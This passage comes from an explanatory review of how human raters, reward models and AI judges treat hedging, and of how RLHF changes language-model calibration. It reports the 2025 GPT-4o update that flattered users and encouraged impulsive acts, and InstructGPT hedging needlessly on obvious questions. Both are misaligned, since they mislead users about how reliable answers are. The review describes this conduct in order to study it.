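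Ali and colleagues also tested ways of handling disagreement among raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, averaging the ratings by 0.229 and taking the majority vote by 0.158. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

Majority votes would also reduce the influence of a minority of experts in the first invented example. If a quarter of the raters are experts and the answer has a one-in-three chance of being right, the hedged version wins 45% of individual choices but only 43% of votes by random panels of three. Optimising on these votes instead of individual choices lowers the model's hedging from 12% to about 5%.

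### Giving experts more weight

A developer who knows which raters are experts can count their choices more than once. If experts make 10% of the choices, counting each expert choice nine times gives the two groups equal influence. In the invented example, this is enough for hedges to win when the answer has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. The weighting also magnifies the mistakes and habits of a few people, such as doctors who hedge to protect themselves legally.

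Some methods try to infer reliability from the ratings. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K options:

$$P(\text{label}) = \beta_i \, P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Here βᵢ is the expertise of rater i, unrelated to the KL penalty. Training estimates βᵢ together with the model, so raters whose labels look like guesses have less influence. The researchers tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, using the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. In one comparison, a model trained with REALM reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for one trained on majority votes.

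REALM can work even when most raters are usually wrong. In a simulation with two-choice questions about everyday physics, two of the three raters were right only 10% of the time. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels. The model could probably answer many of the questions correctly before this training, which would have helped it identify the reliable rater.

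A model has no information about which wording is better, so if most raters share a mild dislike of hedges, the method for estimating expertise could treat them as reliable and the experts as guessers. Ghiasvand and colleagues also found expertise hard to estimate when raters have only two options, the usual format in RLHF. On the physics questions, a mid-sized model gave the rater who was right 90% of the time an expertise score of only 0.28, though it still ranked that rater first.

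*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a related approach for preference data that gives each rater a reliability parameter. The parameter usually multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores, so a less reliable rater chooses more randomly. This approach can't represent a lay rater who consistently prefers the opposite of what an expert prefers. The review also notes that a single reliability parameter per rater stays fixed across contexts. A cardiologist would count as equally expert on heart drugs and contract law.

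Screening raters by their background may not help either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predict which raters answer inconsistently, and found effects too small to be useful for screening or weighting raters. This result doesn't settle whether a medical degree predicts better ratings of medical answers.

### Matching raters to questions

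A developer can send experts the questions they know about instead of weighting them more heavily everywhere. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested this in *The Expertise Problem* with four simulated teachers, each reliable on a different part of a simple control task. A simulated figure learning to walk earned an average reward of 259 when a randomly chosen teacher judged each comparison and 890 when the most expert teacher did. On a pole-balancing task the averages were 396 and 756, but results varied widely between the five runs.

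The simulation gave the algorithm information about which teacher knew most about each comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman warn that this expertise isn't directly visible in real people. Qualifications are a rough guide to it when the question falls clearly within a field.

The invented example shows how much matching experts to questions could matter for hedging, even when the total number of expert judgements stays the same. If experts make a quarter of the choices on every question, hedges never win. If they instead make all the choices on a quarter of the questions, hedges win on those questions whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. Hedges still lose on the other questions unless the reward model generalises from the experts' choices.

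Expert time is scarce, so it matters where it is used. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes hiring people with the expertise to judge long texts as notoriously hard. It adds that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

### Choosing a jury

Weighting and matching usually happen before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for classifying toxic comments that lets a developer change the mix of raters after training. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description from the dataset, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

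When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system they used also predicted individual raters' judgements better than a standard model that predicts the same judgement for every rater, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

A developer could vary the jury with the question, giving most of the seats to doctors for a question about antibiotics and to lawyers for one about a lease. Raters' identities would then no longer be hidden context. But the dataset would have to record each rater's training and include enough of each rater's judgements to predict the rest. The developer would also have to decide how many seats the experts should get.

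Coyne argues that developers should choose raters for what they know when ratings are evidence about facts, and should use a random or representative sample of the public when raters have authority to decide how a system behaves. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters differently for each. Experts should judge whether an answer deserves a warning, since that is largely a factual matter, while ordinary users could decide how formal or friendly the warning sounds. A single question about which answer is better combines these two judgments.

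### Letting each user choose

Another option is to give the reward model a description of the user, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could do this. It combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences, including a preference for high or low confidence. Each model chose between two responses on behalf of a user.

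The best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given the user's full profile of about 200 statements of values. Accuracy was above 99% when only the relevant preferences were given, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under those conditions. The models could follow a stated preference but had trouble finding it in a long profile.

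When a user's values favoured one response and their style preferences the other, the models followed style more often, by about 33 percentage points. According to the paper's discussion, five of the six models leaned towards wordy and confident responses when given no user profile, but its results mention a lean towards confidence only for GPT-4.1-Mini.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar ceiling with newer models and questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The best model identified the response that suited the user 75.94% of the time. It had no user profile, because adding a raw profile makes standard reward models perform worse.

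Neither benchmark tests calibrated hedging. The conversations in EVALUESTEER are about topics such as the importance of family, so a confident response isn't more or less likely to be correct. Even a reward model that followed every profile perfectly could make hedging worse, because users who ask for a confident style would get fewer warnings about doubtful answers. Those who know least about a subject may need the warnings most. A developer could avoid this by letting users choose the tone but not whether the model mentions a serious doubt.

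### When users and expert testers disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between user feedback and the opinions of its own testers. The case concerns flattery, not hedging, but it is a rare public account of how a developer weighed users' feedback against testers' opinions.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because it made the changes at the same time, its account doesn't establish how much the user ratings contributed.

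User feedback affected the release decision as well as the training. The small share of users who trialled the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update based on the user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

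The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for its models' behaviour. They were experts in judging the model, but not necessarily in the subjects users asked about, so their warning is weak evidence of whether doctors or lawyers would reward better hedging. The episode does show that people trained to judge a model can notice a fault that doesn't show up in users' ratings, and that the developer may still side with the users.

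In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change training to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

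## Do reward models and AI judges penalise hedging more than people do?

People can rate only a small share of the answers a model produces during training. A reward model or an AI judge scores the rest, so how often the model hedges depends on how these scorers treat hedged answers. Many of them penalise hedging more than human judges do, although the newest AI judges seem to penalise it much less.

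### How a small bias becomes a rule

Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over a hedged version 53% of the time, roughly as in the older preference data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learns this preference exactly scores the plain version 0.12 points higher. Over 1,000 such pairs, the raters would pick the plain version about 530 times, but the reward model would score it higher every time. Counting which version scores higher shows how consistent a bias is, but not how strong. To measure its strength, researchers have to compare the effect of hedging on the score with the effect of something else, such as whether the answer is right.

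A reward model can also learn a penalty that raters never intended. In the earlier calculation, raters with no opinion about hedges chose the hedged answer less than half the time because hedged answers are wrong more often. A hedge is much easier to detect than a factual error, so a reward model that can't check facts would predict these choices best by scoring every hedged answer lower, including the correct ones.

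People and AI judges also differ in how they react to formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content and preferred the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time on average. Four of five AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs, and the gap for hedging could be larger or smaller.

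### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models react to a stated confidence score. They used RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response.

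The table shows how often each reward model rated the better response higher, first without confidence scores and then with a low confidence score on the better response and a high one on the worse. The last two columns compare two copies of the same response and show how often the model rated the high-confidence copy higher. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Reward model | Better response wins, no scores | Better response wins, misleading scores | High confidence wins, better response | High confidence wins, worse response |
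|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

A careful reader might also mark down a good answer followed by "Confidence: 1", because the combination is odd. The last column is clearer evidence of bias, because a high confidence score on a worse response deserves no reward. The bias can also be strong, since the misleading scores made ArmoRM choose the worse response most of the time. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained by direct preference optimisation that can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker bias.

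Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the last step of RLHF. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model's bias could affect the confidence it learned to state. In 9 of 12 tests, this version had a higher calibration error than one trained without such prompts. On an object-counting task, it was right 50.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 49.7 points, the same error it would have if it claimed full confidence in every answer.

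### Two corrections to the reward

The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model before PPO begins:

1. Take pairs of responses that clearly differ in quality, and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response.
2. Train the existing reward model further to score the high-confidence copy higher for the better response and the low-confidence copy higher for the worse one.
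3. Run PPO with the corrected reward model.

The training in the second step minimises this loss, where σ turns a score difference into a predicted preference, as in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{better, high}}-r_{\text{better, low}}\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{worse, low}}-r_{\text{worse, high}}\bigr)$$

After this training, the Llama-3-8B reward model favoured the high-confidence copy of a worse response 38% of the time, down from 94%. When the scores were misleading, it chose the better response 69% of the time, up from 48%. Its choices between ordinary responses hardly changed.

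The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is the running average, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%.

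On grade-school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 25.7 points after ordinary PPO, 19.1 after PPO-M and 15.5 after PPO-C. Both corrections also raised its accuracy slightly. Across two models, six datasets and two ways of prompting, PPO-M had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24.

The corrections did much less to help readers decide which answers to check. AUC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, rose in only 13 of the 24 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 for PPO-C, and never exceeded 0.70. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lower confidence overall. PPO-C's formula may contribute to this because its reward is linear in the stated confidence, s. The model therefore gets the highest reward by stating either full confidence or none, even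 when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

Both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, use the reward model's score rather than a reference answer to measure an answer's quality, so they inherit the raters' mistakes. If lay raters missed a certain kind of error and the reward model learned to score such answers highly, both methods would teach the language model to state high confidence in them. Raters who know the subject could help by catching these errors, even if they never judged hedging.

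### Hedged right answers against plain wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a verbal hedge instead of the numerical confidence scores that Leng and colleagues used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

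All five reward models tested tended to rank the wrong answers in the opposite order, with the plain one above the hedged one. Averaged over the models and four datasets, the hedged answer ranked higher only about 17% of the time. When the right answer was hedged, the models also chose it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. This drop is a better measure of how strongly the models penalise hedging, because the hedge had to outweigh the difference between right and wrong to change a model's choice.

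The OpenAssistant reward model, which scored weakeners so low in the study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points. However, its accuracy was close to 50% even without hedges, so it had little room to fall. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points.

The penalty depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading reward model, scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on exam questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. It was therefore penalising the hedging phrase itself, almost regardless of whether doubt was reasonable.

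### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. Fein and colleagues located the part of these activations that represents hedging and removed it:

1. They fed the reward model hedged and plain versions of the same answers and recorded the activations just before the final score.
2. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents hedging.
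3. For each new answer, they removed the part of the activations h that lies along this direction, and calculated the score from the rest:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This is like deleting the north–south part of a map position while keeping the east–west part. It needs a few hundred to about a thousand examples per dataset and no retraining.

The accuracy penalty for hedging the right answer almost disappeared, ranging from −3.6 to 1.8 points across the five models. Skywork-Llama-8B now favoured the plain version of the right answer 65% of the time on exam questions it ranked correctly and 34% on those it got wrong. Its preference now depended on whether it ranked the question correctly, which is closer to calibrated hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

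In a separate test of calibration, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model scored highest and whether it got the question right. Removing the directions for these confidence levels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction avoided this drop. In reward models that are already fairly well calibrated, the same direction can apparently encode both an unwanted preference for confidence and useful information about errors.

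Fein and colleagues didn't use the corrected reward models to train a language model, so the effect on a finished chatbot's hedging is unknown.

### AI judges with and without the right answer

AI judges usually give a verdict in words, and developers can show them a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how epistemic markers affect them. In the first part, the judge uses a reference answer to decide whether each of 2,000 answers to questions, written by GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, is correct. In the second, it picks the correct response from each of 823 pairs without a reference answer.

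GPT-4o added common strengtheners and weakeners to these answers, and the researchers checked the results. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on plain answers, followed by the percentage with weakeners. In the pairs, only the right answer has a weakener. The figures for all answers are averages calculated from the published results, except for the human judges, who saw a sample of 100 questions.

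| Judge | Right answers by GPT-4, with reference | All answers, with reference | Pairs, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 → 47.8 | 88.0 → 61.8 | 77.0 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 → 91.8 | 91.0 → 89.9 | 88.5 → 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 → 77.4 | 81.3 → 78.8 | 77.3 → 58.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 → 88.5 | 87.7 → 87.9 | 92.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7 | 89.6 → 79.7 | 93.3 → 88.3 |
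| Nine people | – | 87.3 → 87.0 | – |

When GPT-4's correct answers contained hedges, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in judging them fell by 47.2 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 19.0, although both judges were given the reference answer. Hedges also raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%. It was more likely to mark hedged answers wrong, whether or not they were correct.

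Strengtheners did much less damage than weakeners, and most judges did best on answers with neither. The same order appeared in the human preference data. Unlike the other judges, GPT-4 Turbo barely penalised hedges when it had a reference answer, but without one its accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the right answer had a weakener.

Some of the weakeners arguably changed the answer. About a fifth of them were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know", which a judge could reasonably read as withholding or denying the answer. This may explain part of the penalty.

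Lee and colleagues also show how the bias could distort a comparison between models. As a judge, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's outputs over those of a weaker model 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's outputs, the figure dropped to 22.8%. Warning the judges about epistemic markers or asking them to reason step by step reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Can a reference answer replace expertise?

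The nine human judges were English speakers recruited through a university's online community. Three judged 100 plain answers, another three judged the same answers with strengtheners, and the last three judged them with weakeners. All nine saw the reference answers and were told to rely on their own knowledge rather than search. They were right 87.3% of the time both with plain answers and with strengtheners, and 87.0% of the time with weakeners.

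The sample is small enough that chance could easily hide a penalty of about five points, even if all 300 judgements of each version were independent. Chance is much less likely to have hidden a drop as large as GPT-4o's 10 points or Llama-3-8B's 26 on the same kind of task.

The result suggests that people without subject expertise can ignore a hedge if they know the right answer. A developer who wants raters to stop marking down hedged but correct answers might therefore be able to use lay raters with reference answers instead of experts. But the experiment had no group without reference answers, so it doesn't show that the references helped raters ignore hedges.

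The task was also to judge correctness rather than choose a preferred answer, and someone can mark a hedged answer correct but still prefer the plain version. If a grader gives every right answer one point and every wrong answer none, a model gains nothing by hedging on the answers it is likely to get wrong. Reference answers can remove an unfair penalty for hedging, but the developer needs another rule to reward calibrated hedging.

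### More recent judges

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier, and later models seem harder to sway. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses that people had ranked and rewrote the better one to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts changed. The rewriting overturned 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

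Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, still changed 68.4% of its correct verdicts. Two recent Skywork reward models changed 6% to 7% of theirs, and the other reward models changed 19% to 28%. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger and better-filtered preference data made the Skywork models more robust.

However, these are the same two Skywork models that lost 23 and 27 points of accuracy in the test by Fein and colleagues. The results probably differ partly because "I'm not entirely sure" is a much more explicit sign of doubt than a less assertive tone. The newer benchmark also left out rewritten pairs on which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed with the original human ranking. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose quality had changed, but it probably also removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a judge.

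*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer judges on 500 pairs of factual answers. The right answers used phrases like "It is possible that", while the wrong ones used phrases like "It is definitively established that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding made-up citations to the wrong answers lowered accuracy far more, to 51.0% for Gemma.

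A warning about confident wording raised the two lower scores to about 96%. This doesn't prove that the judges became fairer, because the hedged answer was always the right one, so a judge that started favouring hedges would also have improved. Yin and colleagues don't give results for the unaltered pairs, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors were due to wording. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a well-known public test, and a judge that can already identify the right answer can choose it without relying on tone. The penalty could be larger on questions that the judge can't answer.

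The way an answer is written can still mislead some automated judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested a newer and much cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical judge's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. They found that good calibration didn't protect these judges from bias. Conventional AI judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased overall. Hedging wasn't among the cues tested.

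### AI judges with expert rubrics

Experts can also contribute to automated judging by writing the grading criteria that an AI judge applies, as physicians did for HealthBench. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes such rubrics as a practical source of reward for training. In a table of known biases, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rubric-based scoring for judges that favour a confident tone, but it does not test this recommendation. Neither paper compares hedged and plain answers under an expert rubric.

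A rubric could outweigh the penalty for hedging without removing it. Suppose it gives 10 points for the right dose of a drug and 5 for mentioning a real doubt about whether the dose suits this patient. If a hedge makes the judge 19 percentage points less likely to credit the right dose, as happened when GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers, the answer loses an average of 1.9 points for hedging but can gain up to 5. Without the second criterion, it would only lose points. The expert's main job would be to decide in advance which doubts deserve credit, so that the judge only has to check whether the answer mentions them.

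The number of grades in the rubric may also matter. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) had an AI judge mark students' short science answers. The judge agreed well with experts when there were two grades, but less well as the rubric became more detailed. A judge may therefore be more reliable when asked whether an answer names the source of its doubt than when asked to rate the handling of uncertainty on a five-point scale.

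## How does training on human ratings change a model's calibration and hedging?

Many reward models and AI judges discourage language models from hedging. Comparisons of models before and after training are harder to interpret, because researchers have measured different kinds of confidence, and training can change one kind without changing the others.

### Internal probabilities before and after training

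*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reported some of the first detailed measurements of calibration. The researchers studied models that had only learned to predict text. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

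Kadavath and colleagues also asked a model whether an answer it had just given to an open question was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". When this was above 50%, the answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. A model can therefore have usable information about its errors before anyone rates its answers.

A brief extra experiment tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models seemed badly calibrated, but setting the "temperature" to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This setting raises each option's probability to the power of 0.4 (1/2.5) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1, the adjustment reduces the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

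The adjustment doesn't change how the models rank the options, so its success suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated their confidence and left the underlying information intact. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that the adjustment can't repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training, which is all the training done after a model has learned to predict text. Before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D on a subset of the MMLU exam questions closely matched how often each was right. Afterward, the match was much worse. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other post-training.

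Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after post-training, also on MMLU. The average calibration error of the models' internal probabilities rose from 6 percentage points to 19, and to 22 with the usual chat format. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version was also more sensitive to how a question was phrased.

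### Why accurate raters don't prevent this

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, suggest that reinforcement learning itself worsens calibration, because it encourages a model to put its probability on the answer people like best rather than give each answer a probability that matches how often it is right.

This can happen even if the raters never make a mistake. Imagine a group of questions that look alike to the model, each with two possible answers. The model gives the first answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Expert raters then give one point for every right answer and none for a wrong one. The first answer earns 0.7 points on average and the second 0.3. If the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model, has a weight of 0.1, the odds of giving the first answer become

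$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}\approx 127$$

The model then gives a probability of more than 99% to an answer that is still right only 70% of the time. Better raters would make the model more accurate by rewarding the right answers, but they wouldn't keep its internal probabilities calibrated. Raters are more likely to improve its wording, which they can see and judge.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that the training method is to blame for poor calibration. The researchers further trained Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, brought the calibration error down to 3.4 points. More reinforcement learning left it at 13.5 points, and direct preference optimisation gave a similar result. For some tasks, the examples were the model's own correct solutions,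 so restoring calibration didn't require people to rate how sure the answers sounded.

### Stated confidence after RLHF

Tian and colleagues mainly found that models trained with RLHF can often state confidence levels that are better calibrated than their internal probabilities. They tested five models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Developers hid most of the internal probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. They compared this share with the probability the model stated when it gave one guess, or four guesses with a probability for each.

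The table shows the calibration error for each method, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Tian and colleagues say their measure averages squared gaps, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the percentage-point errors above. Asking for a probability with a single guess helped every model except Claude 1. Asking for four guesses helped all five, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives.

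GPT-4 could also express its confidence reasonably well in words when asked to choose from a list of phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost certain". Its average error was 0.147, with the phrases converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. That doesn't mean it would use such phrases in an ordinary answer.

The tables behind these results compare two measures within the same trained models and don't include stated confidence before RLHF. They therefore don't show that RLHF improves stated confidence, although Ulmer and colleagues describe them that way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did make a before-and-after comparison, asking models how confident they were, as a percentage, in each of four options in turn. The average error rose from 39 points before post-training to 61 points afterwards, with the chat format. At 61 points, the trained models were fairly close to endorsing every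 option, which would have given an error of 75 points because three quarters of the options were wrong.

### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models to express certainty, the RLHF version of GPT-3 tended to use strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the original tended to use weakeners (expressions of uncertainty). InstructGPT, which OpenAI also built from GPT-3, suggests that human ratings can instead make a model hedge more.

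Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off, and that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer was that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. It listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin, then several possible outcomes, ending with "completely obliterating it". The researchers comment that the pumpkin would probably explode.

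The researchers suspect that their own instructions partly caused the problem. They had told the labelers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. The labelers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to favour them too. But the researchers didn't train a version without this instruction or count how often the model hedged. They also picked the prompts to illustrate faults, so the example doesn't show how common the problem was.

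In another example, they asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was "no clear answer", described what "some experts believe" about socks and the brain, and added that there was no hard scientific evidence for these theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this treatment of nonsense as an open scientific question to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. The answer is poorly calibrated despite its hedges, because the model should have rejected the premise with high confidence.

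### Can instructions replace expertise?

Labelers don't need expertise to know what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, so their ignorance probably doesn't explain the model's hedge about it. Experts could have produced the same fault if they took the instruction to mean that a modest answer is always better.

On harder questions, raters need knowledge of the subject to follow the instruction to reward humility well. For raters who lack it, the easiest way to reward humility is to favour the hedged answer every time.

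In the earlier invented example, lay raters chose the hedged version of an answer 40% of the time, whether or not the answer was right. If all the training comparisons came from these raters and the KL penalty's weight were 0.1, a model that began by hedging half the time would end up hedging about 2% of the time. If an instruction to reward humility raised the raters' rate to 60%, the model would end up hedging about 98% of the time. Its hedges would be no more informative, because it would hedge as often on answers with a 90% chance of being right as on those with a 10% chance.

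Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This probably prevented some uninformed ratings, but it relies on labelers recognizing the limits of their knowledge. It also means fewer ratings for specialist questions, where lay users most need a reliable hedge. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so an unjustified preference for a hedge would usually have entered the data without a second labeler checking it.

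More detailed instructions can solve part of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 report links vague labeler instructions both to unsafe answers to dangerous requests and to excessive hedging or refusals on harmless ones. To correct these faults, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify answers using a written rubric that could, for instance, distinguish a refusal in the desired style from an evasive or rambling one. OpenAI then used these classifications as an extra reward during training.

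This works for refusals because a grader can usually judge them from the request and the answer alone. But whether "probably" is justified in "this dose is probably safe" depends on medical facts and the model's reliability. A rater can follow a general instruction to value justified doubt only if someone finds out which doubts are justified.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Models may pick up confident wording before anyone rates their answers. Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. In three of the four, markers expressing certainty outnumbered those expressing uncertainty. The imbalance is less striking than it sounds, because many other markers could not be clearly classed as either.

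They also ranked markers by frequency in various text collections and in the answers of six commercial models. The rankings correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.53), though it isn't known whether the models had been trained on these texts. The result helps explain which markers models prefer, but not whether models use those markers with the right answers. Base models in the study by Zhou and colleagues leaned towards weakeners, so the frequency of markers in pretraining text can't fully explain the later lean towards strengtheners.

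The social setting of a role-play can also change how a model expresses confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked the same trivia questions in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. Since the questions were no harder, these expressions of confidence seem to follow conventions for addressing superiors.

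Another possible cause is a bias towards the model's own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as one supplied by the user. The models were surer of the answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated percentages and 27 when they used phrases such as "high". This is surprising because models tend to agree with users, which should have made them surer of the user's answer.

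Attributing the model's answer to the user reduced the calibration error without any retraining. The model's bias toward its own answers therefore accounts for some of the overconfidence it shows when asked to check them. The bias is a weaker explanation for missing hedges in the original answer, because the model has no earlier answer to favor when it writes that one.

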